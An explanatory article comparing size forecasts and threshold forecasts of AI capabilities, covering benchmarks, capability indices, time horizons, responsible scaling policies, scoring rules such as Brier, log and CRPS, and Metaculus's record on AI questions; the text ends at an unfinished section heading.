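# Forecasting the size of AI capability gains and forecasting whether a capability threshold is crossed

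## What are the two kinds of forecast, and why do AI safety policies need them?

The two main kinds of forecast about what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do are estimates of an amount and probabilities that AI will cross a stated threshold. People have made both kinds about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, users estimate the best score any AI model will have on the exam as of 18 December 2026 (*What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026*, 2026). Traders on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, bet on whether the highest score will reach a given threshold. Octagon AI's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026) lists Kalshi contracts at nine thresholds from 50% to 90%, including one on whether any model will score at least 70%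 before the year ends.

An estimate of the best score is a *size forecast*, which statisticians call a continuous forecast. A probability that the best score will reach 70% by the end of December is a *threshold forecast*, a kind of binary forecast because the event either happens or does not.

A size forecast can be a single best guess, but it is more useful if it also shows how unsure the forecaster is. A probability distribution does this by dividing 100% of probability among the possible values. Soon after the Good Judgment Open question opened in February 2026, when the best score stood at 38.3%, the site's crowd had put 34% on a score of 50% to 55%, 45% on 55% to 65%, 21% on 65% to 75%, and nothing on the other four bands. That is a confident forecast, but it probably came from very few people, because a day earlier the site had displayed equal shares for all seven bands. The median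 of a distribution is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. Here it is about 59%, if the probability is spread evenly within each band.

Other sites show the same information as a median with a range. Metaculus' earlier question about the same exam, *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), displayed a median of 64.6% and a range from 50.6% to 75.1%. Together, the 14 forecasters gave scores below and above that range a 25% chance each.

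Someone must eventually decide the answer to a forecasting question, a step forecasters call resolution. Staff at Good Judgment Open will take the score at about 5 pm US Eastern time on 18 December from a dashboard maintained by the Center for AI Safety, one of the exam's creators. A Kalshi contract pays out as soon as a model crosses the line, at any time before 31 December. A model released at Christmas could therefore settle the 70% contract but would come too late for the Good Judgment Open question. Sometimes a question can't be resolved. In a survey about AI in 2025, forecasters estimated the probability that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would raise its rating of the danger from its models' ability to persuade people. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its list of risks, and the question ended without an answer, according to a review of the survey by the research group Epoch AI.

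Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them should happen. For size forecasts, about half of all outcomes should fall inside ranges like the one on Metaculus. A single outcome is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Even with a hundred independent questions, all forecast at 70%, luck alone would typically move the number of events that happen four or five away from the expected 70.

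### What forecasters put numbers on

The most familiar quantity to forecast is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and it stops being useful once models score near the maximum. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) built Humanity's Last Exam, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests. Models have since come close to the maximum on newer tests too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles. A forecast of next year's scores on these tests is easy to make but nearly useless, because the scores have almost no room to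 rise.

Capability indices are a way around the ceiling on benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, somewhat like an IQ test combines many kinds of problem. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark, relating a model's position on the index to its expected score, and estimates all the curves and positions together. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI value. The units are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so values are meaningful only in comparison, as differences between models or changes in the slope over time. Old values can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new data and refits the curves, so people writing forecasting questions about the index should specify which reading counts.

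An index can be used to measure a *capability jump*, the gain in measured ability from one model or date to the next, especially a gain above the earlier trend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a set of predictions for 2026, put the index's recent growth at 15.5 points a year. At that rate, a four-point gain takes about three months, so this gain would exceed the trend only if the two models were released closer together than that.

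The *task time horizon* measures an AI agent's ability in human working time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt several kinds of software task and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon.

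The figure is a rough measure of task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its set had too few tasks of that length. It has since extended the set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Measurement is still difficult, and the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities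 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Training compute is different because it is an input. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the largest training runs now use about 10^26 or 10^27. A developer chooses this number in advance but does not choose what the finished model will be able to do.

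A model can score high on these scales and still fall short of a threshold that somebody cares about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Why a safety policy needs a forecast

A *responsible scaling policy* is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous abilities to safeguards. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023; other developers call theirs frontier safety frameworks. The rules set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework, as quoted by Epoch AI, rated a model "high" risk for biological and chemical weapons if, among other things, it gave "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training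 in a relevant field" to create such a threat. The developer tests its models for the ability. If a model has it, the developer must have the matching safeguard working before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training a stronger one.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early statement of the idea, uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could help someone build such a weapon, its developer would need strong enough security to stop thieves from copying the model, as well as monitoring and restrictions to stop customers from misusing it. These protections take months to build, and sometimes longer. In October 2024, almost thirteen months after its first policy took effect, Anthropic was still developing the next level of protection against misuse. It planned four layers: checks on who gets special access, software that screens questions and answers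 in real time, slower analysis of past traffic, and a rapid response to new ways of getting around the other layers. For the most extreme abilities, METR thought adequate protection might depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict.

Because of that delay, testing is not enough. A test measures what the present model can do, but the developer has to start building safeguards for a later one. Suppose a developer set a threshold at a particular time horizon, and the safeguard took a year to build. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in that year. The engineers would have to start when the best model could manage only tasks a tenth as long as the threshold, and tests still showed it well below the limit.

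Developers can allow for this with a *safety buffer*, a margin below the threshold at which they act, but deciding how wide to make it is itself a forecast. Anthropic's first policy specified a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale. In its first-year review, the company acknowledged that tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this sort. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk small while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but added that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary".

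A developer in this position could use a size forecast, which estimates how much more capable the next model will be, or a threshold forecast, which estimates the chance that the model will cross the capability threshold before the safeguard is ready. A developer that starts work on a safeguard too late has to choose between pausing and having an unprotected model, but starting early on every possible danger uses up staff and money. METR worried from the start about tests that would constantly raise false alarms.

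Developers have mostly written their thresholds in words, but they can also define them by a measured quantity. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength at the end of that first stage. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, so a threshold based on loss can be easy to forecast and still only loosely connected to the danger.

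Anyone writing or judging such a policy therefore needs to know which form of forecast has been more accurate on AI so far, and how each form can help in deciding whether to start building a safeguard.

### Form, subject and method

The question about accuracy is easy to get wrong because the form of the forecasting question, its subject, and the method people use to answer it tend to vary at the same time.

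Forecasts of size and forecasts of whether a threshold is crossed usually cover different subjects. In the 2025 survey, forecasters estimated scores on five benchmarks and gave probabilities for yes-or-no questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. Cotra divided her predictions for 2026 in a similar way. For quantities with an existing trend she gave medians, such as 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. For extreme milestones she gave only probabilities, such as 10% for the near-full automation of AI research. This division is sensible for making predictions, but it makes the two forms hard to compare because the subjects differ in other ways. A benchmark has past scores to extrapolate from, and anyone can look up the result. OpenAI's biological rating had moved only a step or two, and OpenAI itself decided when it moved. If forecasters did worse on the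 ratings, the yes-or-no form might not be the reason. Either form can be used for either subject. For example, forecasters could be asked whether a benchmark score will pass 70%, or by how many percentage points a model raises a novice's success rate in a laboratory.

People answering the same question use different methods. Some of those who explained their benchmark estimates in the survey had extrapolated past rates of improvement. Others considered which tests AI developers would work hardest to beat, or which results a company might prefer not to publish, and Epoch AI found that at least one called their answer a naive guess. Either a trend line or a hunch can produce a median or a threshold probability. According to Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's headline figure for each benchmark was the median of the individual forecasters' medians. That is a reasonable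 summary of what the group expected, but it leaves out how unsure each person was, which is needed to check calibration.

A fairer comparison would keep the subject the same and change only the form of the forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes fairly close. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. It also asked them when a model would first reach eight hours at that level of reliability. Both questions use the same scale and tests, but the first closes within months, while the second can stay open for years.

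## How are the two forecasts related, and how is each scored?

A size forecast that gives a full probability distribution also gives the probability of crossing any threshold on the same scale. Suppose a forecaster is predicting the best score, out of 100, that any model will have on a new benchmark at the end of next year. Their forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 50 and 70. The cumulative distribution function, *F*(*t*), is the probability that the outcome will be *t* or lower, so the probability of passing *t*, known as the exceedance probability, is 1 − *F*(*t*). In this forecast, it is 50% for a threshold of 60, 16% for 70, 7% for 75 and 2% for 80.

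A single threshold forecast is not enough to work out the distribution behind it. A 16% chance of passing 70 fits a mean of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a mean of 65 with a standard deviation of 5, or a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 20. These distributions give different chances of passing other thresholds. For example, the chance of passing 80 is about 0.1% for the distribution with a mean of 65 and 7% for the one with a mean of 50.

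A set of forecasts for several thresholds comes closer to a distribution than a single threshold forecast does. A forecaster who gives a 16% chance of passing 70 and a 7% chance of passing 75 is implicitly giving a 9% chance of a result between the two. Kalshi's nine contracts on Humanity's Last Exam form such a set. A set like this doesn't show how the probability is spread between neighboring thresholds or how far above the highest one the result might go.

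Metaculus used ladders in a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting bots because its system for submitting full distributions was complicated. For example, it could ask whether US GDP growth would be above 2% and whether it would be above 4%, instead of asking for the figure itself. All the rungs of a ladder depend on one outcome, so they are weaker evidence of skill than the same number of unrelated questions. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* proposes giving each of *N* related questions a weight of log₂(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1). Three rungs then count as 1.5 independent questions, six as 2.4, and nine, the number on Kalshi, as about three. The formula is only a rule of thumb.

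People's answers can depend on whether a question gives a threshold and asks for its probability, or gives a probability and asks for the threshold. Surveys of AI researchers have asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents saw a list of future years and gave the probability that it would happen by each. Others saw a list of probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a number of years for each. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that both versions ask for points on the same cumulative distribution. The answers should therefore agree, but in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 50% point was 34 years away for people given the years and 17 years away for people given the probabilities. Earlier surveys had found a gap in the same direction, and nobody knew which version was more accurate.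 A threshold probability read off someone's distribution can therefore differ from the one they would give if asked directly.

A modest change in a distribution can also greatly change the probability of crossing a particular threshold. Raising the mean from 60 to 65 increases the probability of passing 75 from 7% to 16%. Keeping the mean at 60 and widening the standard deviation to 15 has the same effect. Someone who saw only the threshold forecast would know that the probability had more than doubled, but not whether the forecaster now expected faster progress or had just become less sure. The proportional effect is larger for more distant thresholds. The same five-point shift in the mean multiplies the probability of passing 90 by between four and five, although it remains below 1%.

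### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a threshold forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Suppose the best score on the benchmark turns out to be 72. The forecaster with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 then gets these Brier scores:

| Line | Probability of passing | Did 72 pass? | Brier score |
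|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | Yes | 0.03 |
| 55 | 69% | Yes | 0.10 |
| 60 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 65 | 31% | Yes | 0.48 |
| 70 | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| 75 | 7% | No | 0.004 |
| 80 | 2% | No | 0.001 |

The same forecast, with the same outcome, looks much worse than a coin flip when the threshold is 70 and almost perfect when it is 75.

The log score is the main alternative. Written so that lower is better, it is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The forecast above scores 1.84 with the threshold at 70 and 0.07 with the threshold at 75. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.69.

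The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, even though the first person thought the event ten times as likely. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Someone who had said 0% would get a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. The Good Judgment Open crowd risked an infinite log score when it gave 0% to four of its seven bands. The log score is therefore better at separating forecasters who disagree about rare dangers, but a single 0% forecast for an event that happens can ruin an otherwise good record.

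Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the probability is *b* but reports *p*, their expected score is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

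The term (*p* − *b*)² is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise. The forecaster can't reduce *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.13 at 16% and 0.06 at 7%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will therefore get worse Brier scores on events with chances near 50% than on events with chances near 0% or 100%.

Some rules that look sensible are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability on the correct outcome. Someone who knows a fair die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six would average 0.72 points by saying 17%, 0.80 by saying 5%, and even more by saying 0%.

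Early resolution can also make a proper scoring rule reward dishonest forecasts. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at the end. If a site averages each person's score over the days the question was open, forecasters can raise their expected score by starting with a very high probability and lowering it later. In Metaculus' example, an employee has a 20% chance of losing their job this week and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. On a scale where higher is better, honest forecasts would average 36 points, but forecasting 99% in the first week and 5% afterwards would average 68. Metaculus prevents this by giving everyone a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date. Honest forecasts then average 56 points and the exaggerated ones 48. Questions about whether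 AI will cross a capability threshold by some date need the same correction, because they resolve "yes" as soon as one model crosses it.

### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the Brier score to every possible line and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *y* is the outcome, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the threshold *z* and 0 otherwise. At each *z*, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for a forecast of whether the outcome will exceed *z*. *F* gives the probability that the outcome will be at or below the threshold, but swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change a Brier score.

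The table gives a rough version of this sum. Its Brier scores add up to 1.56, and the lines are five points apart, so the estimate is 1.56 × 5, or 7.8 points. Gneiting and Raftery give an exact formula for normal distributions. If *s* is the distance from the mean to the outcome in standard deviations, here 1.2, then

CRPS = σ [*s*(2Φ(*s*) − 1) + 2φ(*s*) − 1/√π],

where σ is the standard deviation, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal. The result is 7.5 points. About 6.3 of those come from the lines between 60 and 72, where the forecaster thought failure more likely than success and was wrong.

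CRPS has the same units as the quantity being forecast. For a single best guess, it equals the size of the miss, so a guess of 60 with no range would have scored 12. The forecaster scored better than that by giving a range, but widening the range helps only up to a point. With the mean still at 60, a standard deviation of 5 would have given a CRPS of 9.2, 15 would have given 7.1, and 30 would have given 8.9. CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, so across many questions forecasters do best by stating the width they believe.

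The log score also works for distributions, using the height of the curve at the outcome in place of a probability. The rest of the curve doesn't affect the score. *Scoring Rules* illustrates this with two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match. Both gave the actual result the same probability, so their log scores were equal, but one put a lot of probability on results far from it and had a worse CRPS as a result. The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability close to the true value should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions. Meteorologists have generally disagreed, and their view seems more useful for AI capabilities, because if a model scores 72, a developer that expected 70 is far better prepared than one that expected 40.

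### Comparing scores

The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose a rival had used a mean of 65 with the same standard deviation. With the outcome at 72, the rival's CRPS is 4.2, better than the original forecaster's 7.5. The rival also scores better with the threshold at 70, with 0.48 against 0.71 (lower is better). But with the threshold at 75, the rival scores 0.025 and the original forecaster 0.004, so a judge who had asked only about 75 would prefer the forecaster whose mean was further from the outcome. This kind of luck averages out over many questions with thresholds chosen in advance, but AI forecasting rarely has many questions about the same capability.

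Comparing a Brier score with a CRPS is harder still. A Brier score is between 0 and 1 and a CRPS is in benchmark points, but converting the units only partly solves the problem. Dividing the CRPS of 7.5 by the benchmark's 100-point range gives 0.075, which is the average Brier score over all thresholds from 0 to 100. At about three-quarters of those thresholds, the Brier score is below 0.01. The average therefore gives the forecaster credit for being nearly certain that the result would pass 20 and would not pass 95, but people who write yes-or-no questions usually choose thresholds where the answer is in doubt.

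The score also depends on the range of values the question allows. If the range had been only 40 to 90, the same forecast and outcome would have scored about 0.15, twice as high. Metaculus rescaled its scores in this way when it reviewed its AI questions, and called the results for the two forms of question "roughly comparable". The arithmetic is correct, but an average over many easy thresholds doesn't measure the same thing as a score on one difficult threshold.

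A skill score tries to correct for difficulty by comparing a forecast with a simple baseline. When zero is a perfect score, the formula is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score),

so a perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. A common baseline for a size forecast is a flat distribution over the whole range. With an outcome of 72, its CRPS is 13.2 points, and the forecaster's skill is 43%. For a threshold forecast, the usual baseline is 50%. Against it, the same forecaster has a skill of −183% at 70 and 98% at 75.

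These baselines are not equally hard to beat. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, but a flat distribution's CRPS on a 100-point scale ranges from 8.3, if the outcome is in the middle, to 33.3, if it is at either end. The baselines are also inconsistent with each other. A flat distribution from 0 to 100 implies a 30% chance of passing 70, not 50%, and against a 30% baseline the forecaster's skill at that threshold is −44%. Neither baseline includes what is already known about recent progress. If a simple trend line had given a normal distribution with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 10, its CRPS would have been 6.0, and measured against it the forecaster's skill would have fallen from 43% to −24%.

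Pooling questions with different base rates can make forecasts look skillful when they aren't. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed this for weather forecasts pooled from places and seasons where the event is common and others where it is rare. If half the events in an AI forecasting tournament have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 10% chance, anyone who knows which half a question belongs to can forecast 90% or 10% and expect a Brier score of 0.09. Against a baseline of always forecasting 50%, that is a skill of 64%, even though the forecaster has no insight into any particular question.

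Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. They add that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the possible gain from dishonest reporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts. Metaculus' Baseline score, a rescaled log score, doesn't help compare the two kinds of forecast, because Metaculus chose the scale for continuous questions so that their average score would roughly match the average on binary ones. The safest way to compare the two forecasters is to score both on the same outcomes and thresholds, against a baseline distribution that supplies its own probability at each threshold.

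### Giving more weight to the extremes

Safety policies are mostly concerned with the upper end of a capability scale, and CRPS treats every part of the scale alike. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed a way to emphasise the part that matters without encouraging dishonesty. Threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each line by a weight, *w*(*z*), before adding them up:

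twCRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Suppose the weight is 1 for lines at or above 70 and 0 below. For an outcome of 72, the forecaster with a mean of 60 scores 1.5 points and the rival with a mean of 65 scores 1.2. For any outcome below 70, the forecaster would score 0.07 and the rival 0.34. Lower scores are better, so the rival's higher forecast helps it when the result is high and is penalized as a false alarm otherwise. Because the weights depend on the line and not on the outcome, every question counts toward the score, including those with no dramatic result.

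Scoring forecasts only on the cases where something extreme happened can be misleading. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise, with the noise accounting for two-thirds of the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the ideal distribution. Another knew only the long-run distribution and gave it every time. An "extremist" added 2.5 to the ideal forecast, a huge exaggeration given that only 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64.

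| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only outcomes above 1.64 | Threshold-weighted CRPS, lines at or above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but wins when the judge looks only at extreme outcomes. Outcomes usually become extreme because noise pushed them upwards, which no honest forecaster could have predicted. The extremist's exaggeration makes up for the noise in just those cases. Under threshold-weighted CRPS, the extremist ranks last again. The problem disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because an ideal forecaster will then predict most extreme events.

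Lerch and colleagues write that under this kind of judging, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". If judges looked only at results above 70, the best strategy for the benchmark forecaster, who thinks there is a 16% chance of passing 70, would be to cut off their bell curve below 70, rescale the rest to 100%, and declare that the score is certain to pass 70. Similarly, if people look up old AI predictions only after a model has made a surprising jump, the person who predicts a jump from every model will seem to have the best judgement.

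The effect also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over the whole period looked poor when judged only on the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters. On that subset, all four models also seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

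Judges can make a similar mistake with forecasts of when something will happen. Some of the AI milestones people have forecast haven't been reached yet, and scoring only those that have favours people who expect everything early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, recommend a version of threshold-weighted CRPS for such cases. It treats each date up to a fixed cut-off as a threshold, because we know whether the event had happened by then, and gives later dates zero weight. This lets a judge score a forecast of when a model will first reach an eight-hour time horizon before any model has done so. The method also works for medians and for ranges bounded by percentiles, but not for a forecaster's mean date, which depends on how late the event might be if it hasn't happened by the cut-off.

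Weighting a score toward extreme events cannot make up for having too few of them. Lerch and colleagues found that when no outcome falls in the region of interest, the forecast that gives that region the least probability gets the best score, even if it is wrong. In their simulations with 100 outcomes, weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast, and sometimes worse. The Brier score has the same weakness. If 100 independent dangerous thresholds each have a 1% chance of being crossed, there is a 37% chance that none will be. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% for every threshold will score better than one who correctly said 1%.

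## What does Metaculus's record on AI questions show?

In 2023 Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus published what is still the most direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast on AI. They used all the AI questions on the site that had an answer by then: 64 binary questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 continuous ones, with 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. Most of the forecasts date from before March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, so they are weak evidence of how well people can predict today's models.

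Metaculus combined individual forecasts in two ways. Its community forecast was a median that gave more weight to recent forecasts. Its weighted forecast gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremised" the result, which for a probability means moving it further from 50%. Each question's score was an average over the time it was open, so a forecast that stood for two weeks counted twice as much as one that stood for a week.

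| Forecast | Brier score, 64 binary questions | Skill | CRPS, 88 continuous questions | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 0.207 | 17% | 0.096 | 44% |
| Weighted | 0.182 | 27% | 0.103 | 40% |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0% | 0.172 | 0% |

The baselines are a constant 50% for the binary questions and a flat distribution over the allowed range for the continuous ones. Raw Brier and CRPS scores are not directly comparable, so any comparison must use the skill scores.

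Mühlbacher and colleagues concluded that forecasters had performed "considerably better" on continuous questions. To check whether luck could explain the continuous result, they repeatedly resampled the 88 questions. Fewer than one sample in a thousand gave a score as bad as that of the baseline, a flat distribution. The forecasters clearly did better than the baseline, but that doesn't mean they were better at continuous questions than at binary ones.

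The gap in skill also depends on how Metaculus combined the forecasts. It is 27 percentage points for the community forecast and 13 for the weighted forecast. Weighting and extremising improved the forecasts on binary questions and made them slightly worse on continuous ones. In the discussion below the analysis, Mühlbacher noted that the community had been overconfident on the continuous questions where it did worst, and that extremising increased this overconfidence.

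### Would the same forecaster get both scores?

The binary and continuous questions were about different things. Metaculus counted a question as an AI question if it belonged to any of four site categories, which together covered model capabilities, funding, laws, company strategy, export bans, hardware and the popularity of research fields. The analysis does not break down the scores by subject. If more of the continuous questions concerned quantities with a steady trend, they would have been easier for that reason alone.

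Some continuous questions are also about thresholds. Metaculus' example of a continuous question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" The answer is a date on a continuous scale, but the forecaster is predicting when AI will cross a threshold. The single score for all 88 questions may combine forecasts of amounts with forecasts of dates, so it can't be read as a score for size forecasts.

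Even if the numeric and binary questions covered the same subjects, the choice of thresholds could produce the whole gap. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a bell curve for every quantity, with a standard deviation equal to 17% of the question's range. The expected CRPS of a calibrated bell curve is its standard deviation divided by √π, so this forecaster would average 0.096, the same as the Metaculus community. Now suppose someone turns the same quantities into binary questions and puts each threshold a little over 9% of the range from the forecaster's median. With the same knowledge, the forecaster would give each crossing a probability of about 29% or 71% and have an expected Brier score of 0.207, also the community's score.

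If the thresholds were exactly at the median, this forecaster would have to say 50% every time and would show no skill. Question writers do tend to choose thresholds whose crossing is uncertain, but nobody has published how far the thresholds in the 64 questions were from what forecasters expected, so this explanation is possible but unproven.

The choice of range matters as much for continuous questions. If the writers had centred every range on this forecaster's median, the flat baseline would have averaged 0.112, and the forecaster's skill would have been only 14%, below the community's 17% on binary questions. Then doubling the width of every range would have raised the skill to 47% with the same forecasts.

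The actual baseline score was 0.172. A flat distribution averages 0.167 when outcomes are spread evenly across the range, and less when they cluster near the middle, so the outcomes in the Metaculus set must often have landed far from the middle. The quantities may have been hard to predict, or many ranges may have been lopsided, with a long stretch of high values that nobody seriously expected. In the second case, a forecaster could easily beat the baseline by ignoring that stretch.

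Metaculus did not compare the community's forecasts with a trend line. A trend line would match the community's 0.096 if its errors were calibrated and had a standard deviation of about 17% of the question's range. That is 17 points if the question covers the full scale of a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Many simple extrapolations over a few months would probably do at least that well, so it is unclear how much the forecasters added.

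### Were the binary forecasts close to chance?

The Metaculus analysis was partly a reply to criticism in *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023), which reported that the community's average Brier score was 0.126 for all questions on the site but 0.237 for those in its "artificial intelligence" category. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25, so Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random.

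Metaculus's first objection was that Grilo's figure came from only one of the site's several AI categories. With all 64 binary questions included, the score improved to 0.207. Grilo had already warned that other categories existed, and that in the one he used, the weighted forecast scored 0.168, much better than the community forecast.

The reply also disputed what a score near 0.25 means. Someone who chose probabilities at random would average 0.33, and a well-informed forecaster can score close to 0.25 if the events really are uncertain. Metaculus simulated the 64 questions, assuming that the community's average probability for each was exactly right. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the community scored worse than 0.207. Metaculus concluded that the data gave no reason to reject perfect calibration, so it was wrong to call the forecasts near chance. It suspected that AI questions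 were harder than most.

The reply is right about the sample and about random guessing, but its argument from calibration is weaker. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about individual questions. In Grilo's category, 36.5% of the binary questions resolved "yes". A forecaster who gave 36.5% every time would have been calibrated and scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. Nobody could have known the exact percentage in advance, but most forecasters know that "no" is the more common answer.

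Sixty-four questions are also too few to measure skill precisely. If every event had a true chance of either 29% or 71%, and the events were independent, luck would typically move the average Brier score by about 0.02. The gap between the community's score and the 50% baseline was about twice that. This is reasonable evidence that the community did better than a coin flip, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The evidence of real skill is stronger for the weighted forecast.

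A safety policy needs forecasts made long before the event, but a score averaged over a question's lifetime can hide how accurate the early forecasts were. In reply to a reader, Grilo gave the Brier scores for the same AI category at several points before resolution.

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
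| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

A year ahead, the community forecast did no better than always forecasting 50%. The weighted forecast seems to improve as the event gets further away, but this is probably because the rows contain different questions. Only long-running questions have a forecast from a year earlier, and Grilo found that these tended to resolve "no" more often, which makes a good Brier score easier to get. The last row has only 13 questions, so neither column is strong evidence of how well people can predict a binary AI event a year ahead.

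### Forecasts of size in the Open Philanthropy tournament

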